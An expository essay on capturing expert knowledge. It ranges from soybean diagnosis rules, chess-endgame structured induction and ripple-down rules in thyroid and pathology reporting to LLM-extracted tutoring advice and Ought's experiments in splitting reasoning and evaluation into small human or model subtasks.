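The learned rules also relied on experts. Much of what a pathologist knows is what to look at, and the program did not have to learn this because a plant pathologist had already chosen the descriptors, such as stem cankers and rainfall.

It also matters how much chance the pathologists had to correct their rules after seeing them fail. The experts behind PUFF and R1 improved their rules by seeing the programs' mistakes. The 71.8% accuracy is about what one might expect from a first draft, and it's weak evidence about what the pathologists could have stated with more help.

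In 1991, Marion Edwards tried to reproduce the scores of the pathologists' rules but couldn't, even for simple rules. She reports in her notes (Bloedorn and Edwards, 1992, *Soybean data explanation*) that the 1980 paper didn't explain every part of the scoring clearly and that the public data differed from the original. On the public test cases, the pathologists' rules included the correct disease among their answers 83% of the time, averaged over the diseases. But they gave 1,136 diagnoses for 340 plants, an average of more than three per plant, and more than eight for plants with phytophthora root rot.

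One possible reason is that the pathologists described what each disease looks like, which doesn't necessarily distinguish it from the other 14. The AQ program had to exclude the other diseases as it built each rule. If this is the reason, the pathologists may have known how to tell the diseases apart but answered the slightly different question of what each one looks like.

Errors in the data could also favour the learned rules. The public version listed 144 plants as having normal stems but also as having fallen over. Edwards concluded that somebody had probably swapped "yes" and "no" when recording whether plants had fallen over. A program that learns from swapped entries can still do well on test cases with the same mistake, while a pathologist's rule depends on the entries being correct. Swapping the values back removed 73 false diagnoses of brown stem rot, though it barely changed how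 often the rules found the correct disease.

For phyllosticta leaf spot, the pathologists' rule required normal or high rainfall, but the learned rule required normal or low rainfall. The ten cases in the public test data fit the learned rule, but 17 cases in another version of the data, which Edwards obtained from Michalski's group, fit the pathologists' rule. She couldn't determine which was correct.

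The learned rules were probably better on these cases, since 26 percentage points is a large gap. But the size of the gap depends on how hard the team pressed the pathologists and how it scored their answers, so the gap doesn't measure how much of their knowledge was impossible to state.

### Structured induction

The soybean program learned each disease's rule in one piece. For harder problems, this can produce correct rules that nobody can follow. That is a serious drawback if, as Michie argued in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, an expert system has to provide explanations as well as advice. Michie's student Alen Shapiro developed structured induction, which keeps the rules readable. The expert splits the problem into named subproblems, and a program learns a separate rule for each one from examples.

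Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, argued that a specialist hired by a chemical company to interpret spectra may have no expertise in explaining how he does it, because explaining is a different skill. He can, however, supply good examples, as he would for an apprentice.

Suppose that the surveyor from the damp-wall example can recognise rising damp but can't say how. She can still split up the decision about whether to dig the soil away. It depends on whether the water is rising from the ground, whether the wall has a damp-proof course, and whether the soil outside lies higher than the course. A householder can check the course and the soil. The question about the water takes judgment, so it becomes a subproblem. The surveyor suggests two features that might matter and gives her verdict on three walls:

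| Wall | On the lowest floor? | Stops within a metre of the floor? | Is the water rising? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | No | No |

From these the program learns that the water is rising if both answers are yes. This is rule 1 from the original rule base, although she never stated it.

The surveyor then tries the rule on wall D. The patch is on the lowest floor and stops within a metre, but she can tell it comes from a leaking pipe. Wall D has the same answers as wall A but the opposite verdict, which Shapiro called a clash. If both verdicts are right, no rule that uses only these two questions can be correct. So she compares the two walls and thinks of another question, whether the water meter turns while all the taps are off. The program adds it and learns a new rule. Once she is satisfied with the rule, "Is the water rising?" becomes a single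 yes-or-no question in the rule for the whole decision.

The surveyor has stated the decomposition and the questions, but not the rule that combines them. She still has to think of the meter. She can see from the clash that something is wrong, but only after she comes across a wall like D.

### Two chess endgames

Shapiro tested the method on chess endgames because a computer can work out the right answer for every position, which is impossible in medicine or plant pathology. In the harder of his two endgames, White has a king and a pawn one step from promotion, usually to a queen, and Black has a king and a rook. White moves first, and the program has to decide whether White can force a win. This endgame has 209,718 legal positions, and the chess masters Shapiro consulted thought nobody could write down a complete set of rules for them, since players can't consciously inspect most of what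 they know.

The final solution had nine small decision trees, each using at most seven questions. The top one works like this:

1. If White can safely capture the rook, White wins.
2. Otherwise, if Black has a useful way to delay the pawn's promotion, White doesn't win.
3. Otherwise, if a black piece controls the promotion square, White doesn't win.
4. Otherwise, if White is in stalemate (not in check, but with no legal move), White doesn't win.
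5. Otherwise, if Black can prepare a certain attack on the king and the new queen together, White doesn't win.
6. In all other positions, White wins.

Step 2 is a subproblem with its own tree, which tests for five kinds of delay. Four of these have their own trees. Steps 4 and 5 are needed for only 149 positions.

Shapiro and two students, none of them strong players, made the first version. Danny Kopec, a US National Master, then supplied more examples in batches, looking for positions the program got wrong.

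| Stage | Examples so far | Positions still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shapiro and the students | 101 | 1,918 |
| Kopec's first batch | 181 | 227 |
| Kopec's second batch | 261 | 69 |
| Kopec's third batch | 364 | 15 |

The first version was right on 99.1% of positions after four person-weeks. Kopec's batches took another six. After that, it became possible to check the program against a full table of correct answers, and Shapiro used the table to fix the last 15 errors in under two hours. A student who applied the method to a pawn on the neighbouring file, also without a table, got a result that was 94.8% correct.

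With the problem decomposed, 61 well-chosen examples were enough to produce the complete solution. The same program needed 175 without the decomposition, and the trees it produced were correct but hard for people to understand. This comparison understates the benefit of the decomposition, because even without it the program used questions that the team had developed for the subproblems. Shapiro said he wouldn't have known how to find those questions otherwise.

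Programmers also had to write code for each basic question, such as whether White can capture the rook safely. This code averaged about 15 lines per question. The code for one question grew to 55 lines, so Shapiro turned that question into another subproblem. People therefore stated a good deal of chess knowledge themselves and left the program to work out how the answers fit together within each subproblem.

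### A position where correct answers didn't add up

The easier endgame, a king and a pawn against a lone king, revealed a problem with the decomposition itself. Shapiro started from a strategy that divides White's winning chances into separate plans. For example, the pawn might run to the end of the board, or the white king might reach a square from which it can escort the pawn. A colleague had shown that the plans together cover every win when White moves first.

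Shapiro's program dealt with positions where Black moves first. In a few of them, Black can stop the pawn from running with one move or stop the king from reaching its square with another, but can't do both at once. The correct answer to each subproblem is that Black can prevent the threat, but White still wins. Shapiro had to add a question about whether the two defences interfere with each other.

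Someone who checked each answer separately would have approved both and still got the position wrong. In the TEIRESIAS demonstration, a rule was missing. Here every plan was on the list, but the decomposition left out the fact that Black can make only one move. Shapiro found the gap because he had the correct result for every position, and people who split up judgments that nobody can check as a whole won't have correct results to compare against.

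### Tutoring steps from experts and from a language model

Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, asked a language model to infer rules from examples and write them as advice. They used real conversations between maths tutors and children in the first five grades of school, each ending with a mistake by the child. In one, the child was asked how many cookies Mike had left after eating three of his four, and answered ten. The original tutor, a novice, called this a good try and gave the child a point. An expert who saw the same conversation suggested drawing four cookies and erasing the three that Mike ate.

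Cho and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 320 conversations with both the novice's and the expert's reply, and asked it to extract the decisions that experts make before they respond. It wrote eight steps, including identifying the mistake, acknowledging the child's effort, asking probing questions and ending with encouragement.

The alternative came from Wang and colleagues, who had interviewed four expert tutors for a study published in 2024. Their framework has three steps, each with a list of options: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind the strategy.

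Cho and colleagues first gave each set of steps to GPT-4o and had it reply to mistakes in 122 new conversations. They then recruited 500 people who had never tutored maths, 100 for each of five groups. Excluding those who hadn't followed the instructions or paid attention left 85 to 99 in each group. Each person read one set of steps, or none, and replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored all the replies from 0 to 10 for how useful and how caring they were, and also scored its own replies for how human they sounded.

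| Guidance | GPT-4o's replies: points above no guidance | Novices' replies: points below the experts' replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.84 |
| Three steps from interviews with experts | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's steps, written without conversations | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's steps, written from conversations | 0.72 | −0.09 |
| The same, but limited to three steps | 0.62 | 0.46 |

The eight steps drawn from conversations beat the experts' three by 0.25 points when GPT-4o used them and by 0.52 points when novices did (p < 0.01 for both). The novices' gain is impressive for advice that takes a few minutes to read, but it is much less clear that the advice contains knowledge the experts couldn't state.

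The novices' improvement over the experts' framework was mostly in how caring their replies were (0.82 points), and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. Under the eight steps, the tutor begins by acknowledging the child's effort, and about 60% of the novices who read them opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try". The experts' framework also includes encouragement, but only as an option in a long list. Experts could surely have said "start with some praise" if asked for instructions.

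Other tutors had already written such advice down. When Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o general tips from two university teaching pages, its replies scored about as well overall as with the eight steps. Replies based on the eight steps scored higher on usefulness, by 0.40 and 0.60 points, so the steps probably contained something specific to maths. But those replies scored only 0.17 points higher on usefulness than replies based on the experts' framework, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.06).

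The format of the steps may matter as much as their source. When GPT-4o had to fit what it had learned into three steps, novices did no better with those than with the experts' three. Wang and colleagues' framework is also only one framework, drawn from interviews with four people. A stronger test would let the experts watch novices use their steps and then revise the steps, as Kopec did after seeing where the chess program failed.

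### What the model's scores measured

Cho and colleagues checked GPT-4o's grading against eight experienced tutors, who rated 40 replies without knowing where they came from. GPT-4o's overall ratings correlated well with the tutors' (0.71, where 1 would mean the same ranking). The correlation was higher for caring (0.79) than for usefulness (0.54), even though the tutors agreed with one another equally on both. So GPT-4o's grading was less reliable on usefulness, the quality closer to expertise in maths teaching. Cho and colleagues didn't measure whether children learned more.

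The experts' replies scored only about 0.04 points higher than GPT-4o's replies without any guidance. With the eight steps, GPT-4o scored 0.68 points higher than the experts. Its replies may really have been better, since the experts were answering short extracts and may not have tried very hard. But the scores can't be used to measure how much of the experts' expertise the steps captured, because the experts barely beat the unguided model, and steps that reproduced their judgment perfectly would have scored lower than the steps GPT-4o wrote.

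The main results held up when Grok 4 Fast did the scoring, and when two Claude 4.5 models did everything from writing the steps to grading the replies. However, the steps the Claude 4.5 models wrote without seeing any conversations did about as well as those they wrote from conversations, perhaps because they already knew enough about tutoring. With Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, the experts' three steps did better than anything the model wrote.

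The soybean experiment is better evidence that learning can recover something experts left out, because its results could be checked against the diagnoses of the test cases. Cho and colleagues show more convincingly that a model can turn examples of expert behaviour into advice novices can follow.

### Whether a recovered rule is the expert's reasoning

The chess masters thought that nobody could write a complete rule for the rook endgame, but Shapiro's team produced one in about ten person-weeks. An expert's inability to state a rule is therefore poor evidence that no usable rule exists. To split up a judgment, someone can ask the expert what its parts are, collect the expert's verdicts on examples of each part, and learn the rules from those verdicts.

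A rule learned from examples may not be the one the expert uses, though. For the easier endgame, Shapiro also varied the program's settings to generate 128 trees without subproblems. All 128 classified every position correctly, but they differed in size and in the questions they used. A player whose verdicts were always right would agree with all of these trees, so the verdicts couldn't show which tree, if any, resembled the player's thinking.

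The readable solution to the rook endgame had a milder version of this problem. The experts had included a question about whether White was in checkmate, but the program left it out because other questions already gave the right answer. In one position where White was in checkmate, the program's explanation was that the white king stood on the promotion square and delayed the pawn. The verdict was correct, but no chess player would give that reason. Shapiro suggested letting experts set conditions on the rule, such as requiring it to include the checkmate question.

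GPT-4o's steps are even harder to interpret. Cho and colleagues asked for the thinking behind the experts' replies, but gave the model only the replies. These can show that experts often praise a child's effort, but not whether they decide to do so before or after working out what went wrong. GPT-4o also wrote a plausible list of nine steps without any conversations to learn from, so a plausible list is little evidence that the model has found how experts think.

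None of this matters for the rook endgame, because Shapiro checked the rule on every possible position. But a plant pathologist or a tutor will keep meeting new cases, and two rules that agree on all the examples so far may disagree on the next one. If the learned rule for phyllosticta leaf spot reflects a run of dry seasons or a recording error, it could do well on test plants from the same collection and fail in a wet year. Asking the pathologist whether low rainfall is a plausible cause is an easy way to catch this, even if she could never have stated the whole rule.

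## Correcting a rule base one case at a time with GARVAN-ES1 and ripple-down rules

Specialists who cannot state a complete rule can often say what is wrong with one. Researchers in Sydney based a method called ripple-down rules on this ability, after years of maintaining GARVAN-ES1, an expert system that interpreted thyroid tests at St Vincent's Hospital. The laboratory measured the hormones in a blood sample, and the program added a comment to the report to help the patient's general practitioner. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) reports that GARVAN-ES1 was one of the first four medical expert systems to reach routine use, and that its maintainers kept changing it from 1984 until at least 1989.

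### How one rule grows

The maintainers kept "cornerstone cases", which were cases that had forced them to change the rules. After each new change, they reran all of these cases to check that the rules still handled them correctly.

A simplified, hypothetical rule shows what such corrections do. The thyroid produces the hormone thyroxine, and the pituitary gland produces another hormone, TSH, that stimulates the thyroid. When the thyroid is overactive, thyroxine rises and TSH falls. The rule starts out short and changes with each patient it gets wrong:

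1. If thyroxine is high, then the thyroid is overactive.
2. A woman on the contraceptive pill has high thyroxine but a healthy thyroid, because the pill raises the level of a protein that carries thyroxine in the blood. The rule becomes: if thyroxine is high and the patient doesn't take the pill, then the thyroid is overactive.
3. The next patient takes thyroxine tablets, and the dose is too high. The rule becomes: if thyroxine is high and the patient takes neither the pill nor thyroxine tablets, then the thyroid is overactive.
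4. Another woman on the pill has undetectable TSH, so her thyroid really is overactive. The rule becomes: if thyroxine is high, the patient doesn't take thyroxine tablets, and either she doesn't take the pill or her TSH is undetectable, then the thyroid is overactive.

Each correction is sensible, but no pathologist would say the fourth version aloud. The engineer also needs separate rules for the effects of the pill and the tablets, and has to keep their conditions consistent with this rule's. Compton, Ramadan and colleagues write in *A trade-off between domain knowledge and problem-solving method* that people could add rules to systems of this kind very easily, but that new rules invariably affected what the system already did. R1's maintainers had the same problem.

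### Experts justify their conclusions

Drawing on GARVAN-ES1, Paul Compton and Bob Jansen (1990) argue in *Diabetes expert systems* that experts never report how they reach a decision. Instead, they justify why the decision is correct, and the justification varies with the context in which someone asks for it. It is accurate and adequate in that context, but problems arise when an engineer uses it outside that context.

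For example, a student might ask the pathologist why the first patient has an overactive thyroid. She answers that the thyroxine is high. Both of them can see that the patient takes no medicines, so she has no reason to mention the pill. If a colleague had suggested that the pill was responsible, she would have pointed to the undetectable TSH instead. An engineer who writes down her answer to the student gets version 1 of the rule, which wrongly diagnoses an overactive thyroid in healthy women on the pill.

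Maintaining one program doesn't provide enough evidence to say "never." McDermott thought R1's experts knew the conditions for an action but couldn't list them on request, which would produce the same mistakes. Clancey's physicians, who struggled to give reasons for rules they followed every day, fit Compton and Jansen's account somewhat better. If the complete rule is in the expert's head, a patient interviewer can eventually get it out, as Feigenbaum believed. If experts instead put together a reason to suit each case, there is no complete rule to find, and the engineer should record each reason with the case that prompted it.

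### The ripple-down procedure

Compton and Jansen's method, ripple-down rules, does this. In its simplest form, each case gets exactly one conclusion:

1. The program starts from a default rule that always applies. It tests that rule's exceptions in order and moves to the first one that holds, then tests the exceptions to that one, and so on. The last rule that held gives the conclusion.
2. The expert reads the conclusion. If she accepts it, nothing changes.
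3. If she rejects it, she enters the right conclusion. The program shows her the new case beside the cornerstone case of the rule that misfired, which is the case that prompted someone to add that rule.
4. She picks a feature that tells the two cases apart.
5. The program turns this feature into a new rule and stores the new case with it. It attaches the rule as an exception, so that later cases can reach it only through the rule that misfired.

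In the strict version of the method, nobody ever edits or deletes a rule. Here is how the thyroid patients would build a rule base from nothing, with one extra patient whose thyroid is underactive:

| Case | Thyroxine | TSH | Medicines | Program's conclusion | Expert's conclusion | Feature she names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Undetectable | None | No comment | Overactive thyroid | Thyroxine is high |
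| 2 | Low | High | None | No comment | Underactive thyroid | TSH is high |
| 3 | High | Normal | The pill | Overactive thyroid | Healthy, effect of the pill | Takes the pill |
| 4 | High | Undetectable | Thyroxine tablets | Overactive thyroid | Dose too high | Takes thyroxine tablets |
| 5 | High | Undetectable | The pill | Healthy, effect of the pill | Overactive thyroid | TSH is undetectable |

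Each case produces the rule with the same number:

```
Rule 0: always -> no comment
 |
 |-- except Rule 1: thyroxine is high -> overactive thyroid
 |     |
 |     |-- except Rule 3: takes the pill -> healthy, effect of the pill
 |     |     |
 |     |     `-- except Rule 5: TSH is undetectable -> overactive thyroid
 |     |
 |     `-- or else Rule 4: takes thyroxine tablets -> dose too high
 |
 `-- or else Rule 2: TSH is high -> underactive thyroid
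```

When the program gets case 3 wrong, it shows the expert case 1. The two patients differ in their TSH and in whether they take the pill, and she chooses the pill as the condition for rule 3. That condition turns out to be too broad, because rule 3 gives the wrong answer for case 5. The program then shows her case 3, which differs from case 5 only in TSH.

The stored cases also record why each rule was added, which the rules of MYCIN and R1 did not. An engineer puzzled by rule 3 can look up the patient who prompted it, but she will still need a medical textbook to find out why the pill raises thyroxine.

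### What the expert has to do

To state the rule for an overactive thyroid in advance, the pathologist would have to think of every other cause of high thyroxine. With ripple-down rules, she only has to notice a wrong conclusion and name one difference between two patients on her screen. She doesn't need to know how far the difference generalises, because the new rule affects only cases that the old rule would have decided. "Takes the pill" turned out to be too broad, but it could cause errors only for patients with high thyroxine.

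According to a project in the *Proceedings of the Pacific Knowledge Acquisition Workshop 2004*, the method assumes that experts don't make explicit the reasoning they use to judge cases, but are better at spotting what distinguishes one case from another. The soybean pathologists might have done better if they had been asked to compare cases this way. TEIRESIAS also started from a specific mistake, but the physician then had to supply a rule that would apply to every later consultation.

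People may also find it natural to state a rule with exceptions, as McDermott's experts did. In *Knowledge Science and Technology*, Gaines (2000) mentions an early project to encode an oil company's procedure manual, for which rules with exceptions were the most natural form.

### PEIRS and its successors

The first ripple-down system in routine use was PEIRS, which commented on chemical pathology reports at St Vincent's Hospital from 1991 to 1995. According to *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, the laboratory issued about 500 reports a day. PEIRS commented on about 100 of them, and a pathologist checked its comments. Its developers wrote about 200 rules before it went into use. A chemical pathology registrar, a doctor training in the specialty, built the rule base, which reached about 2,000 rules. Compton and colleagues put the total at about 2,400, with each rule taking roughly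 three minutes to add, and estimate that PEIRS came to cover a quarter of chemical pathology. It went out of use when the hospital installed a new information system that couldn't send it cases.

At three minutes each, PEIRS's 2,400 rules take 120 hours to add. At Michie's estimated rate of a hundred rules a year, they would take 24 years. This comparison overstates PEIRS's advantage, since many of its rules were small patches to other rules, and PUFF covered its whole task with 55. But an expert with no training in knowledge engineering wrote PEIRS's rules for four years, while R1's maintainers needed a long course and an apprenticeship. The time needed to add a rule to PEIRS also stayed close to constant as the rule base grew.

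Members of the PEIRS group then founded Pacific Knowledge Systems, which sells the method to pathology laboratories. Its customers have built more than 800 rule bases, the largest with about 16,000 rules. Pathologists write the rules themselves after a few days of training and typically need a minute or two for each. One rule base grew to 3,000 rules over eight years. Its pathologists spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about 10 hours or less in each later year. The total is at most about 98 hours, or two minutes a rule, which agrees with the typical time. Much of this information comes from the company's website, and Compton owns a small share of the company, but laboratories probably would not have built 800 rule bases if they found them troublesome to maintain.

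These times don't include finding the mistakes. If a pathologist spent 20 seconds checking each of PEIRS's 100 daily comments, four years of checking would take more than 500 hours, over four times as long as writing the rules. Pathologists read reports anyway, so the hospital may not have noticed this time. An organisation whose experts don't already review every case would have to pay them to do it.

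Good figures for accuracy are scarcer. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* gives no error rate for PEIRS. It notes that laboratories now issue more than 80% of these patient-specific reports without a human check, which shows how much they trust the comments but not how often the comments are wrong. IBM researchers provided better evidence by comparing four methods for cleaning up Indian street addresses: a commercial tool, a decision tree, a statistical model and ripple-down rules. All four did about equally well on addresses from the area that supplied the training data, but the ripple-down rules did much better on addresses from all over India, presumably because the people who wrote the rules knew what an address should look like.

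However, most of the evidence comes from interpreting laboratory data, a favourable field for expert systems. Compton, Edwards and colleagues (1992), in *Ripple down rules*, observed that medical expert systems seemed to succeed most often there, where, as with PUFF, the system receives each case as measurements. Even in this field, some users were unimpressed by expert systems in general. Bruce Friedman, a pathologist at the University of Michigan, told the trade magazine CAP Today that his laboratory had succeeded only with rules for its own internal use.

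### Repeated rules and the order of cases

Suppose a sixth patient takes both the pill and thyroxine tablets, and has high thyroxine and undetectable TSH. Rules 1, 3 and 5 all hold, so the program reports an overactive thyroid. Rule 4 already covers thyroxine tablets, but it is on a branch that the program doesn't reach for this patient. The expert has to name the tablets again, and the program attaches a second copy of rule 4 below rule 5.

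If case 4 had arrived before case 3, the program would test for tablets before it tested for the pill and would get the sixth patient right. So the same expert, making the same choices about the same five patients in a different order, can end up with a rule base that gives a different answer for the next patient.

Repetition seems tolerable in practice. Pacific Knowledge Systems uses a later version of the method that follows every exception that applies, so one report can receive several comments. A mistake can then come from several branches at once, and the expert may have to correct each one. Richards cites studies in which an expert usually reached a precise enough rule after seeing two or three cases. Commercial versions can also copy a correction to the other branches automatically.

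Sharing knowledge between branches would remove more of the repetition, but it brings back the older problem of a change in one place affecting rules elsewhere. In a variant called nested ripple-down rules, an expert defines a concept once, in its own tree, and uses it as a condition elsewhere. Its designers found that changing a single concept made it hard to keep the whole rule base consistent. Ripple-down rules are easy to maintain largely because a correction in one place can't affect the others, but this means the expert occasionally has to repeat herself.

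### Errors that nobody notices

The program learns only when somebody rejects a conclusion. If case 5 had come before case 3, the program would have correctly reported an overactive thyroid, so it would not have stored the case. The expert's later rule about the pill would have made the program wrong about every patient like case 5. Rerunning the cornerstone cases would not have revealed the mistake, because none of them resembles case 5.

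A pathologist who reads each comment will probably catch this with the next such patient. A laboratory that issues most reports unread might not, and then nobody will add the exception that the rule base needs. The method is also little help with a judgment that nobody can assess as a whole, such as the insurer's 300-page report on damp, unless someone first divides it into conclusions whose errors an expert can recognise.

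Asking experts about rare cases in advance is a poor substitute for correcting the rules as cases arise. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* reports that experts' answers become rather speculative when the data fall outside their experience, and that most possible combinations of data may never occur.

Researchers therefore tried having the program warn the pathologist about unfamiliar cases. It kept a profile of normal values for each conclusion and flagged any case with a value outside the profile. This directly addresses brittleness, because the program can flag a case as new even when no rule mentions what is new about it. But the researchers had to add filters to suppress pointless warnings, such as those about ovulation in male patients. These filters encode the kind of background knowledge that Lenat wanted Cyc to supply.

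### When the output is more than a label

A comment on a blood test is a label that the expert can accept or replace. Some other tasks fit this pattern with a little adaptation. Researchers have flown a simulated aircraft with four ripple-down trees, one each for the elevator, flaps, roll and throttle. *Human-Centric Goal Reasoning with Ripple-Down Rules* (2024) describes rescue agents that do nothing by default, with an exception that makes them dig out a buried person.

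Correcting rules one case at a time is harder when the parts of an answer depend on one another. Compton and colleagues tried the method on ion chromatography, a way of separating the charged substances in a sample, where a chemist has to choose several components and conditions that work together. The program fills in what it can, adds those choices to the description of the case, and runs the rules again until it can fill in nothing more. An expert then corrects any component that is wrong or missing. The team reported surprisingly good results and suggested that enough added knowledge could make it unnecessary for the program to go back and revise its choices. R1 avoided backtracking in a similar way. The approach presumably depends on whether the expert can tell which component is at fault.

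Erudine, a British company, used a similar approach to reproduce the behaviour of old business software. Business analysts compared cases with the old system's results and wrote rules to match. Some of those results were very complex, and constructing them took much more work than naming a difference between two cases. The company eventually closed, reportedly because large customers didn't pay their bills.

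### Language models that write the corrections

People still use the original procedure. *Implementing Knowledge Representation and Reasoning with Object Oriented Design* (Bassiouny, Schierenbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes robot software with a rule that classifies something with a handle as a drawer. When the robot comes across a door, the program asks an expert for a condition that distinguishes it from a drawer, and the expert answers that a door is more than a metre in size.

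Language models can now take over much of the expert's part. Kovács, Verdha and Recski (2026), in *RuleChef*, had a model write text patterns that find personal details in court decisions. Their program collects the patterns' mistakes and asks the model for corrections. They measured the results with F1, a score out of 100 that falls if the patterns miss details or pick out the wrong text:

| How the model wrote the rules | Dates, quantities and code numbers | Names, places and other details |
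|---|---|---|
| In one attempt | 74.2 | 7.4 |
| With corrections | 63.2 | 38.2 |
| With corrections that also passed a test on separate documents | 83.5 | 44.4 |

Corrections alone made the first group of rules worse, as GARVAN-ES1's maintainers would have expected. The test on separate documents serves a similar purpose to the cornerstone cases, but it is less strict because the model may edit or delete old rules, and the program can accept a correction that breaks some cases if it fixes enough others. The scores also vary from run to run, so small differences mean little.

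The test can miss the same kind of error that the cornerstone cases miss. One rule for quantities matched only two passages in the separate documents, both correctly. On new documents, it also matched case numbers such as 1432/03, which look like fractions, until the team used human feedback to repair it.

*Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) uses a procedure closer to the old way of maintaining GARVAN-ES1. One model explains why a prediction was wrong, and another rewrites the faulty rule with more exceptions and examples. The exceptions accumulate inside a single rule, as they did in the fourth version of the thyroid rule. This could be a problem if a language model also has to apply the rule, because *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that frontier models could fail on chains of exceptions in legal rules. A ripple-down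 engine doesn't have this problem, even with the five levels of exceptions in the tree from *Ripple Down Rules for Question Answering* (2014), because it only ever has to test the next condition.

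## Ought's experiments in splitting reasoning into subtasks

In factored cognition, a worker may see only a fragment of the problem, whereas an expert who corrects ripple-down rules sees a whole case each time. Between 2018 and 2020, Ought tested how well people could solve problems under that restriction. It then had language models work through decompositions that its staff had written.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

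Ben Goldhaber ran the first experiment, a relay, in autumn 2018 with help from Ought's team. In *Solving math problems by relay*, Goldhaber and Evans report that 103 volunteer programmers worked on 40 puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that take some insight and a working program to solve. Each player had ten minutes, then handed the notes and code to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. A chain of players ended when one of them found the right answer, which the website could confirm.

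The organisers thought that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The volunteers spent 48 hours in total, or 72 minutes per problem on average, and solved four of the 40. This is limited evidence against the relay, because the players spread their time unevenly and only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five people. Goldhaber and Evans did not rigorously compare the relay with people working alone. They concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient, and Goldhaber later added that the choice of problems, the teams or the software could explain the result.

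The individual chains are more informative than the total. In the longest, 41 players spent nearly seven hours on one problem without solving it. One line of their code wrongly set the entry for a number's first digit to "false", and the line was still there when the last player finished. To find such a bug, a player has to understand both the problem and the program, which is hard to do in ten minutes.

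One player recalled opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading them. The same player made good progress when the notes described a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. So the players could do a subtask that somebody had already isolated, but they had much more trouble isolating one or working out why the pieces didn't work together.

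### Splitting the evaluation instead of the task

Ought's next experiments used trees of questions, and at first the participants had to produce the answer themselves. In March 2019, Ought switched to splitting up the evaluation of answers that somebody else had produced. *What we do and why* (2019) gives three reasons for the change. Any interesting task had needed an extremely large tree. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. Experts or AI systems could also then produce their answers in whatever way worked best.

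In a typical experiment, a judge had to decide what a reviewer thought of a music album but could read at most 650 characters, so never the whole review. Two experts who could read all of it proposed different answers. One was honest, and the other tried to trick the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each question went to a new judge, who had to choose between the two experts' answers to it under the same limits. The experts could lie about anything except quotations from the review.

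Ought acknowledged that it had not shown this to work reliably. It had expected good questioning strategies to emerge as people tried to win, but many of the strategies suited only this game or music reviews. It decided that a few people, in effect knowledge engineers, would have to concentrate on designing them, preferably people who knew some probability and logic.

The trees were also still too large. One ran for more than two months, with 42 sub-questions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and never produced a final answer. Ought then had the two experts agree to explore only one path through each tree, and planned to test strategies one layer at a time.

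### Judging an argument one step at a time

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) avoided endless trees by fixing the arguments in advance. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true, or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotes. A second expert added quotes that undermined the argument.

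At least four participants judged each step. Some saw a subclaim with its quotes and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were true. They saw neither the review nor the other steps. An argument passed only if every step passed.

Participants who saw a claim without any argument did no better than chance. With the full arguments, the procedure rejected 24 of the 25 false claims but accepted only 10 of the 24 true ones, so it was right 69% of the time. Rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time. Ought chose the passing mark and the method for combining participants' estimates after seeing the results, and two other settings it reported were right 59% and 55% of the time. The participants detected some bad steps, but they disagreed too much for the result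 to be reliable.

Ought reviewed the nine false claims that the procedure had accepted under one of these settings and found that in eight of them, the participants had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. For example, one claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But the reviewer wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert found no quote that could expose this, because rebuttals had to be quotes and the problem was something the review didn't contain.

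Another claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotes called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, and mentioned elsewhere that one of them was a college graduate. Ought found many claims like this, where a short quote was convincing only to someone who hadn't read the rest of the review.

Ought thought the steps were still too complex and the rules for rebuttals too strict. It proposed smaller steps and rebuttals that included explanations, but had not yet tried either. The procedure also rejected 12 true claims, and Ought blamed some of these rejections on the experts who wrote the arguments. In other cases, the evidence was hard to divide. For example, a whole paragraph could make it clear that the reviewer liked a film even though no single sentence made it clear.

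### Finding the placebo in a clinical trial

Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, gave the subtasks to a language model, while Ought's researchers wrote the decomposition. One of their tasks was to read a paper about a clinical trial and report whether the control group received a placebo, and if so, what it was. Their first version had two steps:

1. A small model ranks the paper's paragraphs by how relevant they are to the question.
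2. A larger model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, answers from the top paragraph alone.

This procedure correctly classified 71% of 48 trials as having a placebo or not, and it described the placebo correctly in 25% of 20 trials. To find out why it made mistakes, Reppert and colleagues used ICE, a program they had written to record the input and output of every step. The records (or "traces") showed that all 14 misclassified trials did have a placebo, and that step 1 had missed the clearest passage about it every time. In a trial of vitamin C, for instance, step 1 picked a passage about secondary outcomes that merely mentioned "the placebo group" and missed one explaining that this group had received 5% dextrose (a sugar) in water.

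The researchers then wrote a longer decomposition based on how they read such papers themselves. On a trial that gave communities either the antibiotic azithromycin or a placebo, it worked like this:

1. What were the groups in the trial? *Azithromycin and placebo.*
2. Does either group look like a placebo group? *Yes. One received the same liquid without the drug, in an identical bottle.*
3. Could participants tell which group they were in? *Yes.* If so, it may not have been a real placebo, so the answer from the groups is "unclear".
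4. Does each paragraph, taken separately, indicate a placebo? *One does*, and no paragraph rules it out, so the answer from the paragraphs is "yes".
5. Combine the two answers. *Yes*, because "unclear" doesn't contradict it.
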